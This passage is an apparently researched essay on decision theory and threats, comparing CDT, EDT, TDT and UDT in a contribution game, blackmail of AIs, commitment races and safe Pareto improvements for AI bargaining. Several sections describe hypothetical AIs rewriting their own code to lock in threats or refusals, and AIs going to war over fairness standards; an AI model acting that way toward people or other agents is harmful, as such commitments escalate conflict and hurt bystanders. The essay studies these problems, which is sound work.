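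The same participant explained that classical game theorists assume players can't look into one another's heads. Under that assumption, if someone taps a baseball bat and tells you about people they have beaten up, that is still cheap talk. Dai was describing an A who can look into B's head. Different assumptions about what A knows therefore explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. If B follows CDT, it won't punish after a refusal, however well A can see into its head, so A will foresee this and refuse.

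### Parfit's hitchhiker and why TDT may not punish

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that B punishes the cheat if B follows UDT, but may not if B follows TDT. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, but it chooses after updating on what it has observed. Yudkowsky noted that TDT still gives the answer he wanted in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle.

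*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the case as follows. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for you as losing $1 million.

Followers of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying once they are in the city. They know this about themselves in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. If she misreads honest and dishonest people equally often, someone disposed to pay loses $10,990 on average, and someone disposed not to pay loses $990,000. Most of the $10,990 comes from the 1 percent of cases in which she wrongly takes an honest person for a liar.

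A follower of TDT pays, because it reasons that it would not have got the ride if it were not going to pay. Being in the city fits this reasoning, since people who pay usually end up there. In the contribution game, A's refusal counts against B's reasoning. Suppose B believed that A would contribute if B were going to punish. If B is going to punish and A has refused anyway, that belief was wrong, and once B updates on this, it may no longer see any reason to punish. A follower of UDT does not update, so it still judges the policy of punishing by how A was likely to respond at the start.

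Yudkowsky's more general reason was that he could vouch for TDT only when an agent's payoff depends on what it actually does in the conditions it actually faces. But when A contributes, B gets 50 because of what B would have done if A had refused.

| Theory | What B compares | What B takes as given | What B does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of each act | The refusal | Nothing |
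| EDT | Each act as news | The refusal | Nothing |
| TDT | Outputs of its decision procedure | The refusal | Possibly nothing |
| UDT | Whole policies | Only its starting beliefs | Punishes, if that was the best policy |

*Functional Decision Theory* describes FDT, a successor to TDT whose followers ask which output of their decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies, which brings it very close to UDT. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separated two ways in which FDT differs from CDT: FDT's followers evaluate a decision rule without taking their observations as given, and they count logical as well as physical consequences. The paper considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts a million dollars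 in the second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind even when you can see the million. Followers of FDT do leave it behind. MacDermott and colleagues found that they do so because they don't update on what they see, and that a follower of CDT who didn't update would do the same. B can also see what has happened, so not updating leads it to punish.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons to choose this way. People who expect to face transparent boxes or the driver would bind themselves in advance if they could. If it is rational to bind yourself, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had, which avoids the expense of binding yourself and the need to foresee the problem. They add that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. B fails this test if it follows EDT. Before learning what A had done, it would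 fix a penalty for refusal, because doing so would be evidence that A hadn't refused. It would give up the penalty on learning that A had refused, so it would pay to avoid finding out.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the argument from precommitment. The paper argues that a person at a later time decides only what to do then, and should do what looks best from there. If their earlier self can psychologically bind them to do something else, it should, but ordinary reasoning about effects explains why without UDT. On this view, either B has made itself unable to leave a refusal unpunished, or it simply chooses between −5 and 0.

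The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks much of this dispute may be about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be the kind of person who pays the driver, and that someone who can commit to paying should do so. They disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. That question doesn't matter to A, who only needs to know what B will do. B's deposit with a third party both bound B and showed A that B was bound. Following UDT can at most make the binding unnecessary, and A still needs some way to tell that B follows UDT.

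### When the threat pays

To work out when B should adopt the policy of punishing refusal, let *r* be the chance that A contributes if B adopts it, and *s* the chance that A contributes if B does not. In McAllister's formula, each policy has two possible histories, one in which A contributes and one in which A refuses.

- A policy of punishing is worth 50*r* − 5(1 − *r*).
- A policy of doing nothing is worth 50*s*.

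So B gains from the policy of punishing by

(*r* − *s*) × 50 − (1 − *r*) × 5.

B gains from the extra contributions that the policy brings in, but loses whenever it has to punish A for refusing anyway. If the policy raises the chance that A contributes from 20 to 60 percent, B gains 20 on average from extra contributions and loses 2 on punishment, a net gain of 18. If the policy raises the chance only from 20 to 25 percent, B gains 2.5 and loses 3.75, a net loss of 1.25.

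Suppose A reads B's policy correctly with probability *q* and contributes only if it reads B as a punisher. A punishing B then gets a contribution whenever A reads it correctly, so *r* = *q*. A non-punishing B gets one only when A misreads it, so *s* = 1 − *q*. The gain is 105*q* − 55, which is positive when *q* is greater than 11/21, or about 52 percent.

| Chance that A reads B correctly | Value of punishing | Value of doing nothing |
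|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5 | 25 |
| 52.4% (11/21) | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| 70% | 33.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 5 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 |

As A gets better at reading B, doing nothing becomes less valuable, because A makes fewer contributions out of mistaken fear.

The threshold is this low because punishing A lowers B's payoff by only 5, much less than a contribution raises it. If punishing A lowered B's payoff by 50, A would have to predict B correctly two thirds of the time. If it lowered B's payoff by 450, A would have to be right 91 percent of the time.

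But a reading that is right 52 percent of the time would rarely change what a careful A does. A contributes only if it puts the chance of punishment above one third, and that chance depends on both how common punishers are and how A reads this particular B. If A knows what share of agents like B punish, a 52 percent reading should affect its choice only when that share is between about 31 and 35 percent. Outside that range, A should ignore the reading, refusing if punishers are rarer and contributing if they are more common. With a 90 percent reading, the range widens to about 5 to 82 percent.

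Outside the range, A does the same thing whatever it reads, so *r* and *s* are equal. A policy of punishing then gains B nothing, and B loses 5 whenever A refuses. If almost everyone in B's position punishes, A contributes out of general caution, and an individual B gains nothing by being a punisher too.

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment who never met the same person twice were in much the same position. Contributions rose when punishment became possible, but nobody could tell in advance which of the others would punish. Any single student could have stopped punishing without losing a contribution from their current group. We therefore can't infer *r* and *s* for a particular punisher from the average effect of punishment on contributions. Finding them would require knowing how people respond to differences between punishers.

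### What "influence" means here

UDT's defenders think that A's forecast and B's act both depend on the same computation, not that B's punishment reaches back in time and changes A's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. A faulty calculator or a predictor who makes occasional mistakes would weaken the link without removing it.

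They contrast this with two calculators that happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink. The matching color is a mere correlation, and followers of FDT ignore it when they choose.

If A forecasts B's choice by working through B's reasoning, the forecast depends on what that reasoning leads to. If A only looks up how often bridge owners punish, as Neal's Predictor does with groups of people, B's policy makes no difference to the forecast. A might be right about most owners and *r* would still equal *s* for B. The one exception is if the other owners decided by the same reasoning as B, because then the record partly depends on what that reasoning leads to.

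Carlsmith is willing to say that you can "control" the past in such cases. He imagines a deterministic AI and a perfect copy of it in identical rooms, far apart. If one writes something on its whiteboard, the other writes the same words. Each can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000, since its choice has no effect on the copy. Carlsmith thinks this is a clear mistake, because the copies are bound to choose alike and both would be far richer if they sent the money.

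Carlsmith then supposes that someone made the copy on Monday and sealed it away, and that the AI chooses on Friday. If you are the AI, your choice on Friday settles what the copy will do when someone starts it up and gives it the same inputs. You settle what was true all along about how the copy would choose, without changing anything about Monday. Carlsmith finds this very strange but thinks we should accept it. He also notes that the sense of control is strongest with exact copies and fades as the match becomes looser. Most real predictors of B would be far from exact copies.

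Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, replied that the strangeness comes from thinking of "you" as one body in one place. On his account, a decision procedure can affect only what happens after some point when it runs. You, with all your memories, first run when you are born, but the small part of you that handles a simple choice may have run earlier, in the mind of someone predicting what you would do. Soares imagines a lesser predictor who can't predict what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily predict how many boxes you would take. He would say that the shared procedure controls both the prediction and your act, but that you yourself don't control the past. Carlsmith found this coherent but suspected that the remaining difference was about how to use the word "you".

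For the contribution game, Soares's description has the advantage that every cause comes before its effect. A works out what B's procedure would do and contributes or refuses accordingly. Later, B runs the same procedure and acts on the result. A needs to know only the part of B's mind that decides whether to punish, and can work through that part before B exists.

Soares also handles imperfect predictors by splitting the problem into cases. An A who reads B correctly 90 percent of the time is equivalent to one who reasons correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. When A reasons correctly, punishing is worth 50 to B and doing nothing is worth 0. When A tosses a coin, punishing is worth 2.5 less than doing nothing. Weighting the cases by 80 and 20 percent gives punishing an advantage of 39.5, the same as the difference between 44.5 and 5. Soares argues that the rival theories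 agree on how to combine the cases and on what to do when the predictor is guessing, and disagree only about the case in which A reasons correctly. In that case, he thinks, it makes no sense for B to imagine punishing while A still refuses.

To compare its policies, though, B has to imagine its decision procedure giving an output that it doesn't give. A fixed procedure with a fixed input can have only one output, so this is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But B needs numbers for both *r* and *s*. One of them always describes a policy that B's procedure could not have chosen, and there is no agreed method for estimating it.

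A follower of UDT judges policies by its starting beliefs, but Carlsmith also notes that it may be unclear which beliefs those are. B could use its beliefs from just before A refused, or from before it knew anything about A. Suppose B once thought that landowners respond to threats, with *r* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1. It then learned, before A chose, that this landowner almost never pays anyone, which puts both figures at 0.05. Punishing is worth 39.5 more than doing nothing by B's earlier beliefs, but 4.75 less by its later ones.

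## The case that sound targets ignore the threat

In the calculations so far, A predicts B's policy and then does whatever is best given that prediction. But A can have a policy too. If A would refuse to contribute even when it foresees punishment, and B knows this, B gains nothing by being disposed to punish. People who argue this way accept updateless reasoning about policies and apply it to the target as well.

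### A policy for A

A has two policies worth comparing. It can give in, contributing if it predicts that B would punish a refusal and refusing otherwise, or it can hold out, refusing whatever it predicts. If A's predictions are correct, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B punishes refusal | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | −10, +50 | 0, 0 |
| A holds out | −30, −5 | 0, 0 |

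The contribution game's two Nash equilibria also exist here. In one, B punishes refusal and A gives in. B would now lose 50 by dropping the policy, because A would foresee the change and refuse. In the other, A refuses and B does nothing.

A and B prefer different equilibria, and each can get the one it prefers if the other chooses its policy in response. If B looks at A's policy before choosing its own, A should refuse to contribute, because B will then not punish. If A looks at B's policy first, B should commit to punishing non-contribution, because A will then contribute.

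Dai saw this difficulty in his 2009 exchange with Hanson. Reasonable players might reach more outcomes under UDT because it doesn't use backward induction. Dai wrote years later that he had worked on the problem on and off since the exchange without much progress.

For holding out to protect A, B must also be able to tell that A holds out. Suppose B cannot tell landowners apart and knows only what share of them give in. B gets 50 from each one who gives in and loses 5 on each one who holds out, so punishing is the better policy if more than one in eleven give in. A landowner who holds out among many who give in will therefore still be punished. Moving first doesn't help A, because A's protection depends on whether B's policy reflects an accurate picture of how this particular A decides.

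### Two cases of blackmail

The best-known arguments for holding out use blackmailers who do have such a picture. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who predicts AI systems perfectly gets hold of its source code. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, which would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the only way to stop it is for the AI to send the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

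Soares and Fallenstein call this counterfactual blackmail. An AI that follows CDT will pay once the virus is out, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI would refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release it, so the AI loses nothing.

A follower of CDT who was building such an AI, and expected someone to steal its code, would build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein apply the updateless rule, so their AI sticks to the best policy and refuses even once the virus is out. In a sense, they say, the AI acts as if it can't tell whether it is really looking at the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. (They add that choosing by policy isn't enough in a variant called retro blackmail, where the researcher works from an old copy of the code.)

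Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that followers of FDT resist extortion without having to bind themselves first. In their example, mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer writes a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim, at a loss of $1 million each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

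In both cases the harm follows automatically, so the threat is credible. This makes them harder tests for the target than the contribution game, where A can hope that B will decide not to punish. The case for refusing depends entirely on the blackmailer's prediction.

A blackmailer who can mispredict will sometimes make the demand of someone who would refuse, and a victim with a policy of refusing then loses the full $150 million. Suppose the blackmailer is right with probability *q*, both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse. In counterfactual blackmail, people who pay lose 100*q* million dollars on average, and people who refuse lose 150(1 − *q*) million. Refusing is the better policy when *q* is above 60 percent.

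Prediction errors matter much more in mechanical blackmail, because the loss is a thousand times the payment. If the blackmailer is right 99 percent of the time, people who refuse lose $10,000 on average and people who pay lose $990. Refusing is better only when she is right more than about 99.9 percent of the time. She has a strong reason to be careful, since she loses $1 million herself whenever she picks someone who won't pay. But the argument for refusing a perfect predictor doesn't justify refusing every blackmailer who is fairly good at predicting people.

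When the odds do favour refusing, a victim who follows UDT refuses even knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that paying $1,000 would prevent a loss of $1 million. Critics of UDT find this as hard to accept as B punishing A for a refusal that nobody can undo. In both cases, the agent accepts a loss in the situation it can see because of a gain in situations it can't see. So anyone who thinks this reasoning justifies B in punishing must accept that it can also justify A in refusing.

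### Whose policy comes first

If A and B both reason like this, each wants its own policy to stay fixed while the other adjusts to it. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described where this can lead in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

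The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash. In the contribution game, the crash corresponds to A holding out and B punishing, which leaves A with −30 and B with −5.

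Kokotajlo stresses that coming "first" depends on how much an agent has learned about the others when it commits, not on clock time. A landowner who lived a century before B would still come second if he worked out B's policy before deciding what to do. B would come second if it studied how such landowners think and then adopted a policy that suited them.

Two agents can also end up in conflict without either meaning to bully anyone. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each decide to heavily punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that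 this is a big problem, but he thinks AIs would be more prone to it than people because they could bind themselves by altering their own code.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argues that rational agents have no reason to commit in a panic. On its account, agents face only two deadlines and can think as long as they like before them. The first comes when they read the other players' commitments by simulating them, and the second when they have used so much computing power on their own decision that nobody else can simulate them.

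This would help if agents could put off learning about each other while they thought about everything else. The researcher Martín Soto doubts that they can fully separate the two. An agent that thinks about what its opponent might do is running a rough simulation of it, and even general thinking about incentives may reveal what others are likely to do. An agent that fears such discoveries has some reason to commit while it still knows little.

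### Different starting beliefs

Soto's main argument is that being updateless doesn't prevent these collisions and may make them more likely. An agent that responds to what the other side does can always avoid a collision, but the other side can then steer its choice. The agent can prevent this by fixing its choice in advance, but then it is betting that its opponents will back down. Which approach looks better depends on the agent's starting beliefs, which can differ between agents.

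For example, suppose A in the contribution game believes that 20 percent of the agents who might threaten it are stubborn, meaning that they would punish even a landowner known to hold out. If A gives in, it loses 10 to every threatener, but if it holds out, it loses 30 to a fifth of them, or 6 on average, so A holds out. B believes that 30 percent of landowners would give in to a stubborn punisher. Being stubborn is then worth 11.5 to B on average, so B becomes stubborn. (B could look at each landowner first and spare those who hold out, but then every landowner would have a reason to hold out.) When these two meet, A ends up with −30 and B with −5, although each has followed the best policy by its own starting beliefs.

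Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can learn without abandoning its policy, and so has no reason to fear information. Soto agreed that such agents can learn, but argued that they have to decide in advance which of their future acts should depend on which discoveries, and that no rule for making this decision works for every set of starting beliefs.

Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by itself. As an AI improves, beating a human at Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. Smarter agents would find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would end up wrecking both their interests. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't determine which policy A or B should adopt.

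### Giving in just rarely enough

Yudkowsky has a more specific proposal, which he explains with the ultimatum game. One player offers a way to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Ultimatum Game*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, notes that if both players do what they would have precommitted to do, they seem headed for "precommitment warfare", with no obvious way for either to go logically first, and that nobody has derived a formal solution.

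Suppose you think a fair split of $10 is $5 each, and the other player demands $6. If you always accept, you encourage people to demand more than their share, but if you always reject, you get nothing from anyone whose idea of fairness differs from yours by even a cent. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly under 5/6. The other player then gets slightly under $5 on average, and so would have done a little better by asking for $5.

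| Demand | Chance of accepting | Demander's average | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Arbital gives a formula that makes larger demands slightly worse for the person making them. If someone offers you *q* dollars, with *q* below 5, you accept with probability (5/(10 − *q*)) raised to the power 1.01. A demand for $6 then brings in about $4.99 on average, and a demand for $9 about $4.97. The exponent is just above 1 because the aim is to remove the profit from an unfair demand without ruining someone who may have made an honest mistake.

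The same rule works in the contribution game, but A has to refuse much more often. If A thinks it owes B nothing, it should contribute just rarely enough that B expects to lose by threatening. B gets 50 when A contributes and −5 when A refuses, so A should contribute with a probability slightly under one in eleven. A could contribute more often if punishing lowered B's payoff more. If it lowered B's payoff by 450 instead of 5, A could contribute almost 90 percent of the time and B would still not profit from threatening.

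Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races occur only among agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. An agent that follows his rule responds the same way to a demand for $6 no matter how early the other side committed to it, so the other side gains nothing by committing early.

But the rule discourages only agents who take it into account. B might have settled on its demand before considering agents like A, or might think most of its targets will give in. It might also reason as A does, and conclude that it will lose out if it doesn't insist on a certain amount. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can exploit a target who never lets threats pay. But such a target may still get hurt, and if enough of the agents it meets have already committed to their demands, the policy could be worse for it than giving in.

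Honest disagreements also lose money. If B believes its fair share is $6 and A believes B's fair share is $5, they fail to agree about one time in six and lose the whole $10 each time. A also needs to know B's payoffs to work out the right probability, and B needs to know that A is responding probabilistically.

Dai answered that he didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from this one game to a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought there might be no tidy solution, and that agents might just try to win commitment races by being as clever as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't derive the solution from first principles, and said he had been describing properties it ought to have.

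### Extortion or a fair share

A's calculation also depends heavily on what A thinks it owes. If A believes that a fair contribution is 4, from which B would gain 20, A can meet the demand for 10 about 45 percent of the time without making the demand worthwhile for B. If A believes that the full 10 is fair, it should simply contribute. A therefore has to know whether B is extorting money, as a gang does, or collecting a debt, as a tax office does, before it can decide how to treat a threat to punish non-contributors.

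We might try to tell them apart by asking whether the punisher would want to carry out the harmful act if it didn't influence anyone. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe threats in roughly this way. B's punishment fits the description, since B loses 5 by carrying it out. But so do the fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where students gave up their own money to punish free riders. So we can use the test to identify threats, but not to decide which of them are unfair.

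A more promising test compares A's position with what it would have been if there had never been a project. In the contribution game, giving in leaves A with −10, whereas A would have had 0 without the project, so the threat looks like extortion. Now suppose A's crossings are worth 15 and other people have already paid for the bridge. A gets 15 by refusing and 5 by contributing. B's threat now takes something from A but still leaves A better off than if there were no bridge, and most people would see this as making a free rider pay.

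Yet B could demand 14 instead of 10, leave A with 1, and still pass the test. We need a standard of fairness to say how much of the 15 B may claim, and Kokotajlo's two AIs fought over such standards.

Holding out can also be a form of extortion. In the ultimatum game, a player known to reject anything less than $9 will get $9 from a follower of CDT, who prefers $1 to nothing. That player is both refusing a low offer and threatening to leave both sides with nothing. A sound target therefore needs more than the rule "never give in to threats". If every landowner followed only that rule, nobody would have to pay for a bridge they all wanted. But if a landowner gives in whenever B calls a demand fair, B has a reason to call every demand fair.

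Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could test every plan it considers for exploitation and reject any plan that fails. This would let the AI accept reasonable demands without a full theory of fairness, but its safety would depend on how good the test was. An opponent that could simulate the AI in detail could search for a demand that should fail the test but passes.

### Making clashes less harmful

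If A and B can't agree on who should yield, they may also fail to agree to drop conflicting demands, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and neither can check the other's commitment until later. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made the same one. But each may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer to make no exceptions.

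DiGiovanni instead favours leaving the demands as they are and changing what happens when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It is "safe" because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair, or on what would have happened without it.

A surrogate goal is one example. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed.

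In the contribution game, A could adopt a surrogate goal by handing its decision to an agent that minds B burning 5 as much as A losing 30. That agent would contribute just as often as A would have, so B would still collect its 50. The only difference is that a failed threat would leave A with 0 instead of −30. Surrogate goals therefore don't free A from extortion, but unlike a policy of holding out, they don't reduce B's payoff, so B has no reason to resist them.

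B has to believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do so in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener to carry out. Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Separating the steps matters because a model might be less likely to give in if its prompt showed that nobody would really get hurt. The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

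*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a different method, which it calls a token game. The players first agree what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write down moves that have no effect in themselves. In the paper's example, two players face a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede outright, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede, since swerving is always better, but the players can use that move in their agreement.

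| Moves | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", for example, player 2 actually concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8, which gives payoffs of 5 and 3. Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume they will make it the same way. Neither player ends up worse off, whatever they would have done in Chicken, and they never have to settle who ought to swerve.

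Payments between players made such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. In the contribution game, B cannot pay A. If it could, it could offer A 20 for contributing, which would leave A with 10 and B with 30. B would then have little need for threats.

Agents can also agree to renegotiate after a clash. In an example of DiGiovanni's, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both keep their demands but adopt programs that respond to a clash by proposing a struggle for control without the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents would choose to use such programs, and under which nobody ends up worse off than if they had fully conceded to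 the other side. By that standard, a clash in the contribution game would leave A with at least −10 and B with at least 0.

Making clashes less harmful could also make threats more tempting. At present, punishing is worthwhile for B only if more than one landowner in eleven gives in. If a failed threat no longer reduced B's payoff, any chance of success would be enough. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if the other side doesn't raise its demands in response. Some early AI might also make a crude commitment that permanently rules out these schemes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first round of tests for whether current models are willing to make such commitments, and says a staff shortage is holding the work back.

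The conditions that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found are demanding. The agents must commit independently of each other, and each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Two AIs that exchange source code might meet these conditions. A landowner who decides before B exists can't submit a program alongside B's, and he can't inspect B's program to see whether it would honour the agreement.

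## Commitments adopted after the prediction or after the choice

A landowner who decides before B exists can rely only on a forecast of B. When B appears, it may commit itself to punishing everyone who refused, but it is unclear whether that commitment could have influenced his choice. People who think the threat is empty hold that no commitment can influence a belief the landowner has already formed. UDT's defenders agree, but deny that B needs to make a commitment. The timing doesn't matter for a landowner who refuses whatever he foresees.

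### Three orders of events

All sides agree that a commitment can work, as the visible deposit did, if B makes it in full view before A has formed a belief.

Suppose instead that A has formed a belief about B but has not yet contributed or refused. B's commitment can still influence A's choice if A hears of it in time. Otherwise it has no more effect on that choice than a secret deposit would.

But A might also foresee a commitment that B has not yet made. If A knows B well enough to expect that B will vow next year to punish refusals, A has reason to contribute this year. This leaves open whether B will still have a reason to make the vow next year.

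*Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, considers a similar question in counterfactual mugging. It treats Omega's prediction as a copy of the agent made at a particular moment. Before that moment, a follower of CDT would commit to paying, because the copy would inherit the commitment. Afterwards it would not, even if it hadn't yet seen the coin, because it could no longer affect the copy. A follower of EDT would still commit after the copy was made if it hadn't seen the coin, since its commitment would be evidence that the copy pays too. Neither would commit after learning that it had lost the coin toss.

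The same reasoning applies to B if we assume that A's forecast was accurate enough for B's commitment to be evidence of what A predicted.

| When B gets the chance to commit | B follows CDT | B follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before A forms a belief about B | Commits | Commits |
| After A forms a belief, but before B learns what A chose | Does not commit | Commits |
| After B learns that A refused | Does not commit | Does not commit |

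A follower of CDT would commit to punishing only before A forms the belief, while a follower of EDT would do so at any time before finding out what A did. Even an EDT agent created a century after A's refusal would commit to punishing if it did not know how A chose.

### What a follower of CDT turns itself into

A follower of CDT that can rewrite its own code has reason to prepare for such problems. Soares and Fallenstein show how far this gets it, using a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent goes through four stages:

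1. It has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. They play each other once, each caring only about its own payoff.

At stage 1, the agent expects any change it makes to itself to carry over to its copy. It makes itself cooperate with the copy because it will then get 2 instead of 1.

Suppose the agent missed that chance. At stage 3, each agent regards the other as separate from itself and assigns some probability *p* to the other's cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so neither agent rewrites itself, and both end up with 1. The agent has the same preferences at both stages, but at stage 3 it assumes it can't affect the other's behaviour.

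Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself at time *t* to follow, from then on, whatever policy has the best causal effects as judged at *t*. Decision theorists on LessWrong call the resulting agent "Son of CDT". It does well in problems that begin after *t*, but not in those that began earlier.

Suppose a follower of CDT rewrites itself at seven o'clock and later faces Newcomb's boxes. It takes one box and finds the million if the Being examined it after seven, but takes both boxes if the Being examined it earlier. In that case, it could no longer influence at seven what the Being had seen, so it had no reason to make itself give up the $1,000.

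Similarly, a B that rewrites itself at *t* may become an agent that punishes landowners who form their beliefs about it after *t*, but it has no reason to become one that punishes those who formed their beliefs earlier. If B began to exist only after A had refused, it never had a chance to rewrite itself early enough.

Some CDT followers have no reason to change. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a population of mostly TDT or UDT followers, with a few CDT followers whom nobody can identify. If random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, the CDT followers do better. With the payoffs above, they usually get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, while two cooperators get 2 each.

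### Retro blackmail

In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, the researcher makes the same threat as in counterfactual blackmail, that the AI must pay $100 million or lose $150 million to the virus. This time the AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets its original source code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict what the AI will do with the opportunity.

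The AI would be better off if it were the kind of agent that commits to refusing. Whether it makes that commitment depends on how it thinks about the copy of itself that the researcher is studying.

| | An AI that started with CDT | An AI that treats its choice as the output of its code |
|---|---|---|
| What it thinks the copy will do | Whatever the copy would do anyway | The same as the AI does now |
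| If it commits to refusing | It can't deter the researcher, and loses $150 million if the virus comes | The copy commits too, so the researcher doesn't release the virus |
| If it does not commit | It can still pay $100 million if the virus comes | The copy doesn't commit either, so the researcher releases the virus |
| Its decision | Does not commit | Commits |

The AI that started with CDT sees only risk in the commitment. If it is certain that the copy won't commit, it will pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment, because being able to give in would save it $50 million. It would see the commitment the same way if it could commit before the researcher obtains the code, because the researcher will still make the prediction from the original code, which the AI can't alter by changing itself.

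Choosing by policy solves this problem only if the AI also counts the logical consequences of its choice, as UDT requires. An AI that compares whole policies but counts only their causal effects would also pay, because none of its policies causally affects what the copy does.

Suppose A forecasts B's behaviour from B's original design, and B can later turn itself into a punisher. If B started with CDT, it reasons that it can't change A's forecast and that the commitment could only make it lose 5. A foresees this and refuses to contribute, so B gets nothing. If B reasons like the AI in the right-hand column, A foresees that B will commit and contributes, so B gets 50.

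### A policy without a date

If B follows UDT, it doesn't need an opportunity to commit. Its policy is the output its decision procedure gives for the input "A has refused". Like the sum of two numbers, this output doesn't begin to exist at a particular time. B's policy therefore can't come too late, but A may still have no way of knowing it. The policy can influence A's choice only if A's belief about B already reflected how B would decide.

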